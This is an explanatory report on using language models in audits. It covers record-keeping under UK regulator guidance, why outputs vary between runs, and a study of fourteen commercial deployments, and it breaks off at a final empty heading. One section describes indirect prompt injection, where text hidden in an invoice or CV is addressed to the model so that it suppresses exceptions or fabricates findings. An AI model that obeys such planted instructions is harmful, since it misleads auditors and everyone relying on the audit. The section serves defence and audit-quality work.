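# Using language models to support audits: records, validation and hidden instructions in reviewed documents

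## Audit evidence, and where a language model enters an audit

An audit examines records, systems or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. The criteria may come from an accounting standard, a law, a contract or a company's own rules. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve every supplier invoice above £10,000. That rule is the criterion, and the year's invoices with their approvals are the evidence. The auditor tests the rule by checking that invoices above the limit have two approvals. An invoice for £18,400 with only one approval is an exception, which is an item that departs from what a rule, control or standard requires and that an audit should find. One exception may be a slip, but forty would suggest that nobody enforces the rule, and the auditor's conclusion about it would change.

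Auditors usually test a sample of items rather than the whole population, which is the full set of items in question. They can use a random sample to estimate how common exceptions are in the population. For a risk-based sample, they select items where they expect trouble, which may catch more exceptions but does not support such an estimate. Either method provides reasonable assurance, not certainty, and the auditor can still make two kinds of error. A false finding is a reported exception that does not exist, and a hidden exception is a real one that the review fails to report. Hidden exceptions are usually harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to recheck an invoice that seemed correct.

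The audit file is the record of the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, sets the rules for it. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), the file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its significant judgements. The team records which items it tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. It can identify purchase orders by their dates and order numbers. For a systematic sample, it can record the source, starting point and interval, such as every 125th shipping report from number 12345, so that anyone can find and recheck the same reports. Spoken explanations may clarify the file but cannot replace it.

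Financial audits, in which an independent firm examines a company's accounts, are the best-known kind. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and report to its management and board. In a certification audit, an outside body checks an organisation against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI systems. A newer kind covers AI developers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, dates the act to 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes the duty as "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such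 models and no financial interest in the developer. The engrossed bill, a version that preceded the final text, also tied these audits to "generally accepted auditing standards" (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Existing audit terms fit these audits fairly well, with the section's requirements as the criteria and a material deviation from them as an exception.

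### From file to finding

UK firms had begun using AI tools on live audits by June 2025, according to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025). A language model is only one part of such a tool. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) also describes the other parts, and the £18,400 invoice would pass through most of them.

The invoice arrives as a file, perhaps a scanned PDF, and software extracts its text. For a scan, the software uses optical character recognition to identify letters and digits in the image. For a PDF made on a computer, a document loader can read the characters stored in the file. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page. The tool may then split a long document into segments and give each a fixed identifier, so that the model can cite the passage behind each statement and a reviewer can find it.

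Next the tool assembles the prompt, which here means everything sent to the model as instructions and context, including text taken from documents. For the invoice, it might contain a description of the approval rule, a request to list the amount and the approvers, a required format for the answer, and the extracted text. The model's output lists the invoice number, the amount and one approver, and marks the invoice as an exception. Other software may check the output's format or turn it into a score. Finally, a person reviews the result against the invoice itself or a general understanding of the company, and decides what goes into the audit file as a finding.

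Errors can enter at any of these steps. The FRC lists five kinds of deficiency in a model's output: invented information, omissions, distortions of meaning, faulty reasoning, and inconsistencies. Errors outside the model matter as much. If character recognition drops a digit and turns £18,400 into £1,840, the model will correctly apply the £10,000 limit to the wrong amount and report no exception, and a reviewer who reads only the output will not notice the mistake.

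### Three uses, and what depends on the output

How much harm that error does depends on the use to which the auditor puts the tool.

In document review, the model goes through each invoice and reports whether the approvals are in order. If an auditor also reads every invoice, the output mainly directs the auditor's attention, and the auditor will probably notice the lost digit. In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm uses a tool to summarise board minutes but still requires the auditor to read them, so it accepts more deficiencies in the tool's output than it otherwise would have. In its 2025 guidance, the FRC also allows that a team may need to document less about a research tool when it checks all the outputs against the cited sources. If no person reads the invoices, the conclusion on every invoice that the model passed depends on the model and on the software that supplied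 its input.

In sample selection, the tool works through the whole population, say 6,000 invoices, and picks the ones that an auditor should test by hand. The FRC's second example does this with sales contracts. A model extracts signs of risk, such as refund terms or an unusual length, and evaluates the ones that call for judgement. A separate component then computes a score for each contract, and contracts above a threshold become the sample. An auditor tests those in detail, so a contract picked without good reason wastes some time but does little other harm. A mistake can last among the rejected items, those that the model did not select or flag, because nobody in the example checks the selection contract by contract. For instance, an £18,400 invoice that the tool scored as if it were for £1,840 could drop out of the audit. The auditor has to stay alert for signs that the tool is sorting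 badly, but the firm's confidence in the items the tool left out comes largely from tests it ran before putting the tool into use.

Pattern detection starts from the ledger, where the invoice is recorded as an entry with a date, an amount, an account and the name of whoever posted it. The tool looks for unusual entries, such as a round sum posted late on a Sunday to an account that rarely receives such payments. The 2025 FRC example uses other kinds of machine learning for this, not necessarily a language model. A flagged entry is only a lead, since it may be proper. The tool may also miss a fraudulent entry that looks ordinary, particularly if someone has posted it the same way all year. The output determines which entries a person investigates, so the auditor's conclusion about fraud depends on the assumption that the riskier entries were among them.

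### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same input, whereas a repeated spreadsheet calculation should give the same number. The variation comes partly from the model and partly from the machines that run it.

The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks the next token. The decoder may draw that token at random in proportion to the probabilities (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Suppose the model is about to state whether the invoice carries a second approval, and gives "absent" a probability of 0.55 and "present" 0.45. Over many runs of the same request, a decoder that draws at random would pick "present" about 45 times in a hundred.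 Each token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so the rest of the answer, including any explanation, will tend to follow from whichever word the decoder picked.

Users can usually turn this randomness down with a setting called temperature. At zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, which here would be "absent". That ought to settle the matter, and in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in 2025, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the total:

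(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so large. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. An auditor's request can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. These differences can change which token ranks first when the top two are almost level. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as present in both production services and offline use.

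A model's output can also change for reasons other than chance. The provider may update the model, or a tool that looks up background material may find different material the next day. According to Hydari and Iqbal, repeating an output exactly requires the same model weights, context, decoding procedure, random-number generator state and numerical environment. A firm can control much of this if it runs the model on its own machines, but usually not if it uses a commercial provider. Fixing the random seed does not prevent changes on the provider's servers.

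Small numerical differences therefore matter most on items where two possible answers from the model are nearly tied. This is a problem for an auditor because those items are likely to include the ones that need judgement.

### Why a document can act as an instruction

In the prompt, the audit firm wrote the instructions and the supplier wrote the invoice. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and continues it with the most probable text.

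*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and careless software ran them. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data could never be run as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. The article's example is a recruitment tool that uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the tool, because the tool passes the CV's text to the model. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

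In an audit, a hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection: text in reviewed material that is addressed to the model and that a human reader is unlikely to notice. This is possible because software can extract characters that a reader would not see on the page. Bush and Gray warn in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert from July 2026, that such text can suppress negative findings or cause a model to fabricate information. The result would be a hidden exception or a false finding. Audits are also vulnerable because much of the evidence comes from the organisation under examination or from companies that deal with it, and some of them have an interest in the result.

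The model will not always follow an instruction hidden in a document. Developers train models to give priority to the user's instructions, and a tool can mark document text as data. David C accepts that such measures lower the risk but doubts that any will remove it, and he advises against using a language model in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An auditor who rereads the page may not see the instruction. Someone has to compare the page with the text the model received, which requires a copy of that text.

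### Reconstructing, repeating and being right

Three properties of the work are easy to confuse. Work can be reconstructed if another person can see from the file what the input and output were and what the team did with the output. It is reproducible if rerunning the same input with the same configuration gives the same output. It is correct if the finding matches the facts.

The test in the UK standard is whether an experienced auditor can understand the procedures, results and judgements. *Can Large Language Models Act As "Co-Auditors"?* (Emekci, 2026), which proposes that models assist auditors under human responsibility, takes audit standards to require more than this: work that a competent auditor could reproduce. A team could pass the UK test with a model whose answers vary, provided that the file holds the answer the team relied on and explains how the team used it.

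Researchers can clearly separate the other two properties when the task is simple enough. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, so checking whether two runs agree is as easy as checking whether either is right. Audit findings are harder to compare because two runs may word an exception differently and cite different lines of the same invoice. The team must decide beforehand whether that counts as the same result.

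Two firms might use a model to check the £18,400 invoice from the earlier example. The first runs the model on its own server under fixed conditions and keeps the scan, the extracted text, the prompt, the model version and the output. Character recognition has misread the amount as £1,840, and the model wrongly reports no exception. The firm can fully reconstruct and reproduce this work, but running the request again would give the same wrong answer. A reviewer could find the error by comparing the saved text with the scan. The second firm uses a commercial service, where the model correctly reports a missing approval. Nobody saves the prompt or the extracted text, and the next day the same request returns no exception. The firm can neither repeat the correct result nor show how it was produced.

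## The UK regulator's guidance on what to record

The FRC issued its guidance *AI in audit* on 24 June 2025. The firm that lost its prompt in the last example would have kept it if it had followed this guidance. Half of the guidance is an example about testing ledger entries. The other half sets out what a firm should document about a tool that uses AI, and the FRC wrote it to clarify two existing duties. The FRC's quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires a firm to have suitable technology and to document how it deals with the risk of not having it. ISA (UK) 230, the documentation standard described earlier, governs the audit file.

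A tool that checks invoices for a second approval performs an audit procedure, so the FRC expects the team to document it on the audit file. The team may not need to record on the file that it used AI to draft working papers or answer questions about the firm's own methods, unless an experienced auditor would have to know this to understand the basis for the audit report or a significant matter. The firm still documents such tools centrally.

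### The central record and the audit file

A firm may use one tool on hundreds of audits, and describing the tool's development in every audit file would waste effort. The FRC therefore divides the record-keeping between the firm and the audit team.

| Subject | Central record (the firm) | Audit file (the team) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, why the firm uses it, and the broad type of technology | A brief description, and how the tool helps to assess risk or obtain evidence |
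| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool, such as the data or transactions it can handle | The team's assessment against those criteria, and how it ensured that the input was complete and accurate |
| Development | Choice of model, sources of training and test data, measures against bias | Any configuration or modification by the team |
| Versions | When the firm approved and retired each version | Version numbers of the tool and the model |
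| Testing and approval | Main steps of certification, including tests of the tool's operation | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Use | Training and guidance for staff | Data and prompts entered, and how the team used the output |

The FRC expects more detail in the central record when a tool is used on many audits, but if one team adapted the tool for one client, more needs to be recorded on that client's file.

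The firm also documents how it made the tool explainable enough for its purpose. The FRC defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions. It accepts approximate explanations of how the input influenced the output, and does not expect people to follow the inner workings of a neural network. For the invoice tool, a reference to the line where the model found each approver's name would probably provide much of the explanation needed.

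Under this guidance, the file for the £18,400 invoice would hold the scan, the prompt, the version numbers and a note of what the auditor did with the answer. It might still lack the extracted text, which reads £1,840 and would explain the lost digit. The FRC asks for the data that the team put into the tool, which is the scan. The extracted text is created inside the tool, and no item on the FRC's list clearly covers it. The list also doesn't separately mention a copy of the model's answer, although ISA (UK) 230 requires a team to document the results of its procedures. A firm that wants reviewers to find extraction errors should add the extracted text to the record.

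### When a team may record less

The FRC wants records to be proportionate because "over-documentation can divert time and resource" from work that does more for audit quality.

A team may leave out the version number if controls block every version except the latest approved one, in which case the firm documents the control centrally. The audit software in the FRC's journal-testing example has such a control. A reviewer can work out the version from the date of the test and the central history of approvals. For example, if the firm approved version 3.1 on 1 March and replaced it on 14 June, a test dated 2 May used version 3.1. This method fails if something that affects the answer can change while the version number stays the same. A provider might update the underlying model while the tool remains at 3.1, and a control on the tool would not detect the change. The FRC asks for the version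 numbers of both the model and the tool, so a firm that relies on this exception should make sure its control covers both.

The FRC also allows a shorter record for a research tool when the team checks every output against its source, since it matters little which model wrote a statement that an auditor has confirmed. But this check finds only invented and distorted statements, not omissions. Suppose the company faces four lawsuits and the tool reports three, each with a citation. The auditor could confirm all three without learning about the fourth. The exception therefore works well when the team relies only on the statements it has confirmed. To treat the list as complete, the team would need evidence of how often the tool misses things. That can vary with the version, prompt and settings, which a shorter record may leave out.

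### Recording only the last run

Under the guidance, a team that has run a tool several times may use its judgement to decide whether to document the key aspects of every run or "of the final instance only". Recording only the final run often does no harm. For example, an auditor may notice that a scan lacked its second page, upload the complete file and run the tool again. The first answer has no bearing on the conclusion because it was based on an incomplete file. Auditors may likewise discard superseded drafts under ISA (UK) 230.

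The allowance is riskier when the input stays the same and the answer changes. Take the earlier example, in which the model had a 45% chance of wrongly reporting a second approval, and suppose a team repeats the request until it does. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting that answer within *n* runs is

1 − 0.55ⁿ

This gives 45% for one run, 83% for three and 95% for five. Even if the model reported the exception correctly nine times out of ten, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten runs would be about 65%. The file could then show a single run, an approved prompt, the right version and no exception.

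An auditor can bias the results without intending to. If they expect an invoice to be in order, they may assume that a reported exception is the model's mistake and run the request again, but accept a clean answer the first time. Over many invoices, this habit would remove true exceptions along with false ones.

ISA (UK) 230 partly limits the problem. Auditors who find information inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter must document how they dealt with the inconsistency. An earlier run that reported an exception seems to count as such information. But a single invoice is rarely a significant matter by itself, so the team could usually still record only the last run.

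It is safer to record how many times the team ran the tool, why it repeated each run, and any earlier answer that would have changed the finding. The team can also set the number of runs in advance, along with a rule for settling disagreements. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC suggests having a model attempt a task several times, then having a person or another model select the best answer or combine the answers. This can make the result less sensitive to chance, but a reviewer would need all the attempts to judge the selection. The FRC's concern about excessive records matters less here, because software can log every run without taking up the auditor's time. The firm could keep the full log centrally and leave only the count and the reasons on the file.

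### Tools that suppliers change

Many firms buy their tools or build them around a commercial provider's model. The FRC accepts that a supplier may not disclose a tool's full development history. It still expects the firm to document how its use of the tool meets auditing and ethical standards, and how it ensured that any use of data for training or testing was permissible. The firm should also know which versions the supplier supports, and whether, how and when the supplier will update the tool. If the supplier will not share its test results, the firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended.

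When a supplier updates a tool continuously without giving it version numbers, the FRC asks the firm to document how it ensures that the tool remains appropriate for its purposes, and leaves the method to the firm. The firm could, for example, run a fixed set of 200 invoices, 50 of them with known exceptions, through the tool every week. If the tool finds 48 of the exceptions one week and 41 the next, the firm has good reason to suspect that the tool has changed and knows roughly when, though not what caused it.

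Such a test gives evidence of how well the tool worked around the time of the audit. It does not let anyone repeat the team's own request on the same model, which the supplier may have since replaced.

### Certification and recertification

A weekly test needs a starting point, which normally comes from certification, where a firm satisfies itself that a tool works as intended. The 2025 guidance asks firms to document the main steps of certification. In March 2026 the FRC described what those steps can involve when a tool contains a language model.

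The firm certifies a tool for a particular use. A tool that has passed for summarising board minutes has not passed for checking invoices, although some of the same tests may count towards both. The work usually has three parts:

- **Inputs.** The firm can seldom examine the data that trained the model, because providers may not share it. It can examine the prompts that its own specialists wrote and the information sources that the tool consults. It cannot examine in advance what an auditor will type during an audit, so a tool that relies on auditors' own prompts may need closer review in use.
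- **Design.** The firm considers whether the parts of the system fit together in a way that should give consistent results, and checks the logic of individual components where it has access to them.
- **Outputs.** The firm tests the tool on ordinary cases, edge cases, varied cases and cases aimed at known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. These tests may carry more weight than they would for other software, because so much about the model is closed to the firm.

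For the invoice tool, edge cases might include an invoice for £10,000.01, one that the same manager approved twice, and one in euros.

The FRC does not set a pass mark, because the number of errors a firm can tolerate depends on how auditors use and review the output, as with the board minutes. The central record should include the test results and the tolerance the firm chose, because a reviewer would learn little from the word "certified" alone.

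Firms may also release a tool to a few teams before they fully certify it. Those teams often carry out the usual procedures in full alongside the tool, which protects the audit and lets the firm compare the tool's results with its auditors' results on the same items.

Under the FRC's guidance, a firm can choose to recertify a tool after an update that materially alters its performance, before a materially different use, when problems appear, when standards or policies change, or after a certain time. A firm can recertify after an update only if it learns of the update, and a supplier may not announce it. The FRC also suggests that firms monitor the quality and consistency of outputs, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. For a tool without version numbers, this monitoring may be the only thing that prompts a firm to test it again.

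### Which rules bind an auditor

The FRC calls its 2025 guidance "not prescriptive" and assesses firms only against its quality management and auditing standards. The enforceable test for the file is therefore the experienced-auditor test in ISA (UK) 230. Completing every item on the FRC's list is not required to pass this test, and may not be enough if the team never explained why it accepted the model's answer.

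The United States has two documentation standards. AS 1215, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, applies to audits of listed companies. AU-C 230, from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, applies to most private companies. Both are binding and apply the same experienced-auditor test. Fieldguide, a vendor of audit software, says this test does not change when AI drafts a working paper. The company advises that the file name the tool and its task, show the data the tool used, and record the team's testing of the output through to approval.

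AS 1215 is stricter than ISA 230 about contrary evidence. Under ISA 230, auditors must explain how they resolved an inconsistency but need not keep incorrect or superseded documentation, whereas AS 1215 requires them to keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant finding or issue. A US team would find it hard to defend discarding an earlier run that reported such an issue.

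The US has no separate auditing standard for AI, and CalCPA, the California society for accountants, advises firms to apply the existing standards without waiting for one. In October 2026 the AICPA added a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), the partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools in use, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them properly. These duties resemble the FRC's entries on suitability and approval. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the AICPA plans to add more questions and answers on auditors' own use of AI. Such publications can help auditors apply the AICPA's standards but have no authority of their own. The AICPA's questions and answers on audit technology,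 issued a year earlier, are also nonauthoritative, according to RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025).

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, including the version of ISA 230 that the UK's standard builds on. It held roundtables on AI tools with 243 participants. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants found the existing standards sound but wanted more practical clarity and more consistent application. The board responded with a series of four guides. The first, issued on 11 November 2026, explains what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life, the responsibilities of firms and audit teams, and how to assess the risks. The *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* describes the guides as non-authoritative, with no new requirements. The guide on use within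 an individual audit, probably the most relevant to the audit file, is due in April or May 2027.

Revisions to the auditing standards could bring binding changes. Cohn (2026), in *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*, reported proposed revisions to three standards in August. IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* identifies these as ISA 330 (responses to risk), ISA 500 (audit evidence) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures), so ISA 230 is not included.

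Guidance from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, is also non-authoritative, but its short list is in some ways more demanding than the FRC's. *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) calls for documentation that lets another professional understand the design and use of the tool, the specific data and assumptions, the logic applied, the outputs and the basis for the auditor's conclusions. For a language model, the logic is harder to document than the outputs, and the AUASB concedes that a tool's logic can change and that repeating the work may not be possible.

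### Prompts in internal audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, gives more practical advice on prompts. Its August 2026 guide, *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, recommends that auditors record the prompt, document how they validated the output, and clearly separate AI-assisted analysis from their own conclusions. In one sample prompt, the auditor asks a model to extract the totals from 20 invoices without estimating any of them and to cite the source text for each amount. For the misread invoice, the cited text would also show £1,840, so the auditor would have to compare that text with the scan.

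The IIA also recommends splitting a complex task into several prompts. In its example, an auditor asks for the ten main risks in a company's treasury department, then for tests of risk number three, then for the evidence needed for each test, and then for a working-paper template. The last prompt makes little sense without the earlier prompts and answers, so a useful record has to include the whole conversation. The IIA also advises auditors to keep refining a prompt until the answer meets the audit need. This is sensible when the first prompt was vague, but it carries the same risk as repeated runs if the auditor stops as soon as the answer is convenient. A record of only the final prompt would not show this.

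The IIA wants outputs to remain "auditable and reproducible". Its guide is advisory, but its Global Internal Audit Standards, which bind internal auditors who claim to follow them, similarly require that another competent person be able to repeat the work and reach the same results. Sending the same prompt to a commercial model again may not produce the same results. Documenting the auditor's own check of each finding against the invoice would be more dependable, because another person can repeat that check without the model.

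### Hidden instructions

Neither of the FRC's two documents mentions hidden instructions. The nearest category in the 2026 guidance is "information quality risk", the risk that a tool uses misleading, erroneous, incomplete or irrelevant information. The main remedy the guidance offers is access to complete and accurate sources in a well-organised catalogue. That would not be enough here, because a genuine invoice with the right amount can still contain text addressed to the model. The FRC also limits the guidance to audit quality and excludes cybersecurity risks, such as putting a client's data into cloud applications. It does recommend testing edge cases and known weaknesses, so a firm could include documents with planted text in its certification tests.

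The Australian and internal-audit guides do not mention hidden instructions either. The AUASB comes closest when it warns that someone may use AI to fabricate documents that appear to come from third parties, and suggests confirming the evidence directly with those parties. Confirmation might not reveal a hidden instruction, because a supplier could truthfully confirm that it sent an invoice containing one. According to Bacudo, the risks that the AICPA aid identifies in companies' use of AI are data risks, model risks, hallucinations, explainability and bias. Hidden instructions do not appear in that list or in the IAASB's published description of its first guide, although the full documents may cover them.

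A team that follows the FRC's list will usually keep the original document, so an investigator could extract its text again and look for planted instructions. But a different extraction program, or a later version of the same one, might not recover the text the model received.

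## The same request sent again to fourteen commercial deployments

An auditor who has kept a prompt, the settings and the model's name may still get a different answer by sending the request again. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of fourteen commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular provider. Twelve of them changed at least one conclusion although the request stayed exactly the same.

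The task resembled an audit in that experts check a medical device's documents against a regulator's requirements, much as an auditor checks invoices against an approval rule. Suzuki used public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on home blood glucose meters. The requirements came from FDA guidance and set minimum numbers, such as how many meters a study should include. For each requirement, the model had to choose the label Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine, give a short reason, and quote word for word the passages it relied on.

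Suzuki built 70 prompts of this kind, the longest about 500,000 characters, for seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Customers can reach each model through two routes, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud platform, so there were fourteen deployments. Each deployment received every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days, for a total of 9,800 requests.

The study measures reproducibility, so Suzuki did not check which labels were right. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that funded the study and sells one of the systems in it, a document-assessment pipeline designed to give repeatable results. No one outside GFLOPS has yet reproduced the pipeline's results. The figures for the commercial services are easier to check, because any customer can send similar requests.

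### One meter, three answers

One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements on each meter at each glucose level. Suzuki sent this requirement and the documents for one device to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 five times on the same day.

In the third run, the model answered Satisfied and quoted the precision studies, in which the manufacturer had used ten meters and three lots of test strips. In the fourth run, it answered Not satisfied and quoted different studies from the same document, on interfering substances and on the share of red cells in the blood, in which the manufacturer had tested five meters twice each. In the other three runs, it answered Cannot determine.

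If these were audit results, the third run would show no exception and the fourth would show one. Checking the quotations against the document would not establish which result is right, because both quotations could be genuine. The two answers seem to apply the requirement to different studies. An expert would have to decide which study it covers, and might not notice the question after seeing only one of the answers.

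### How much the deployments varied

The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave different results in at least one run. The first three columns of figures cover the five runs on the first day, and the last covers all ten runs.

| Model | Route | Label | Cited passages | Whole output | Label, both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
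| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 61 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 70 | 19 |
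| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Azure OpenAI | 10 | 15 | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 70 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 | 27 |

Ten of the fourteen deployments returned a different label for the same request within the first day. All fourteen varied somewhere in their output, but much of that variation was only in the wording of the reason, which may not matter to an auditor.

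A deployment with a zero in the table may still be unstable. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a different label on each run, five runs would all give the usual label 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

On the first day, labels changed in 101 cases across the fourteen deployments, and 81 of these involved Cannot determine. In the other 20, the model switched directly between Satisfied and Not satisfied. The 81 would also matter in an audit if a person reviewed only the items the model could not decide, because the same item might go to a person on one run but not on the next.

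The cited passages changed more often than the label. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited a different passage on 23. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the same label on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of them. Suzuki counted two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character, so the true number of differences may be higher. An audit file that held only the label would not show these changes in the evidence that a reviewer has to check.

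Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently through Anthropic's service and Amazon's, although the version and requested settings were the same. Its cited passages changed on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and 1 through Amazon's, and its output changed on 31 and 2 respectively. These differences are too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.006 for passages and p < 0.000001 for output). The difference in labels, four prompts against none, could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Suzuki found no clear difference between routes within a day for the other six models.

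For every prompt and route, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on a given day. But the label changed between the first day and the second on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other. The model's identifier stayed the same, and a firm that tested the model on only one day would have concluded that its labels were stable.

### Settings that providers refuse or ignore

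Suzuki requested temperature 0 from every deployment to turn off random sampling. Eight deployments rejected the setting: both OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, through both routes. Suzuki removed it, so these eight ran with the provider's default sampling. The four Google deployments accepted the setting without an error, but Google's documentation states that these models ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. A record that listed only the requested temperature would be wrong for twelve of the fourteen deployments.

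Random sampling explains part of the variation in those twelve, but it does not explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on four prompts at temperature 0.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and differences in those steps could lead to different answers. Eight deployments let the user reduce reasoning, so Suzuki sent them the prompts again at the lowest setting. Label changes became more common in seven of the eight. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42. An auditor who reduces reasoning to get steadier answers may therefore get less steady ones.

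Shorter prompts made output more consistent for only some models. Suzuki replaced the full documents with six selected passages, about 8,000 characters in total, and sent 49 such prompts to all fourteen deployments. Three deployments returned identical output on every prompt within a day, but nine still varied on 48 or 49 of the prompts.

### How other customers' requests change an answer

At temperature 0, the remaining variation can come from rounding, because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many customers' requests it handles in one batch. Each core of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model, can add up a whole row of numbers by itself when the batch is large. With a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a row between several cores and then add their subtotals.

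The same request can give different results because it is processed in a batch with other customers' requests, which vary. An auditor can neither control nor record those requests. Many engineers had blamed a race between cores, in which the order of addition depended on which core finished first. Thinking Machines rejected that explanation for ordinary use of language models, because the same batch gives the same result every time.

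Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how much of an answer changes after one different token. They ran 350 requests one at a time on a small open model, ran them again on a busy server, and compared the 512-token answers. The first few hundred tokens usually matched, and some answers matched completely. But after the first different token, usually almost none of the remaining tokens matched. Two answers can therefore look very different because of a single near-tie between two possible tokens.

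Suzuki tested the effect of batching directly with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own server. The server software has a batch invariance mode that makes it add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Suzuki sent the 70 prompts from eight senders at once, five times each, with the mode on and then off. With it on, each prompt gave the same output all five times. With it off, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. A second open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on 57 prompts. Its outputs did not vary with the mode on, but with it off, the output varied on 50 prompts and the label on 4.

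Nothing else changed between the two conditions, so the test shows that batching caused the variation on this server. It does not show how much of the variation in commercial services has the same cause, because Suzuki could observe those services only from outside and most of them were also sampling at random.

### Making every stage repeatable

Repeatable results require the same input text as well as a repeatable model. Suzuki's pipeline therefore keeps each stage the same and records a hash of that stage's output. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. Comparing the hashes from two runs shows the stage at which they began to differ.

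The pipeline first extracts the text. It reads most pages from the characters stored in the PDF and uses optical character recognition on the rest. The recognition software is a model on a shared server. When Suzuki turned off the model's batch invariance and processed sixteen documents at once, the extracted text changed in 13 of the 42 documents with scanned pages and in none of the 294 others. The misread invoice from the earlier example could therefore come out as £1,840 on one run and £18,400 on the next.

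The pipeline then cuts the text into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software uses these embeddings to find passages close in meaning to the requirement. When an ordinary server without batch invariance embedded several documents at once, it produced different numbers for nearly every one. The pipeline avoids this by processing one passage at a time.

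Next, the pipeline selects the six passages that best match the requirement. It scores every passage for the device, so the order of the documents makes no difference. Many search tools save time by comparing only some of the passages, and their results can depend on how the search index was built. After Suzuki rebuilt one common tool's index with the documents in reverse order, the tool returned the same top six passages for only 5 of 33 queries.

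The model then writes its assessment with batch invariance on and temperature at 0. Finally, a fixed rule checks each quotation against its source and removes any it cannot find. If none remain, the rule changes the label to Cannot determine. This happened to 32 of 776 assessments in the main run. The rule catches invented quotations, but not genuine quotations from the wrong study.

Suzuki ran the whole pipeline on 337 documents, then repeated the run in different orders, with interruptions, with several items at once, on a later day and on a second machine with the same GPU model. Every hash matched at every stage. The pipeline also gave repeatable results on documents about infusion pumps.

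### What repeatability costs and where it stops

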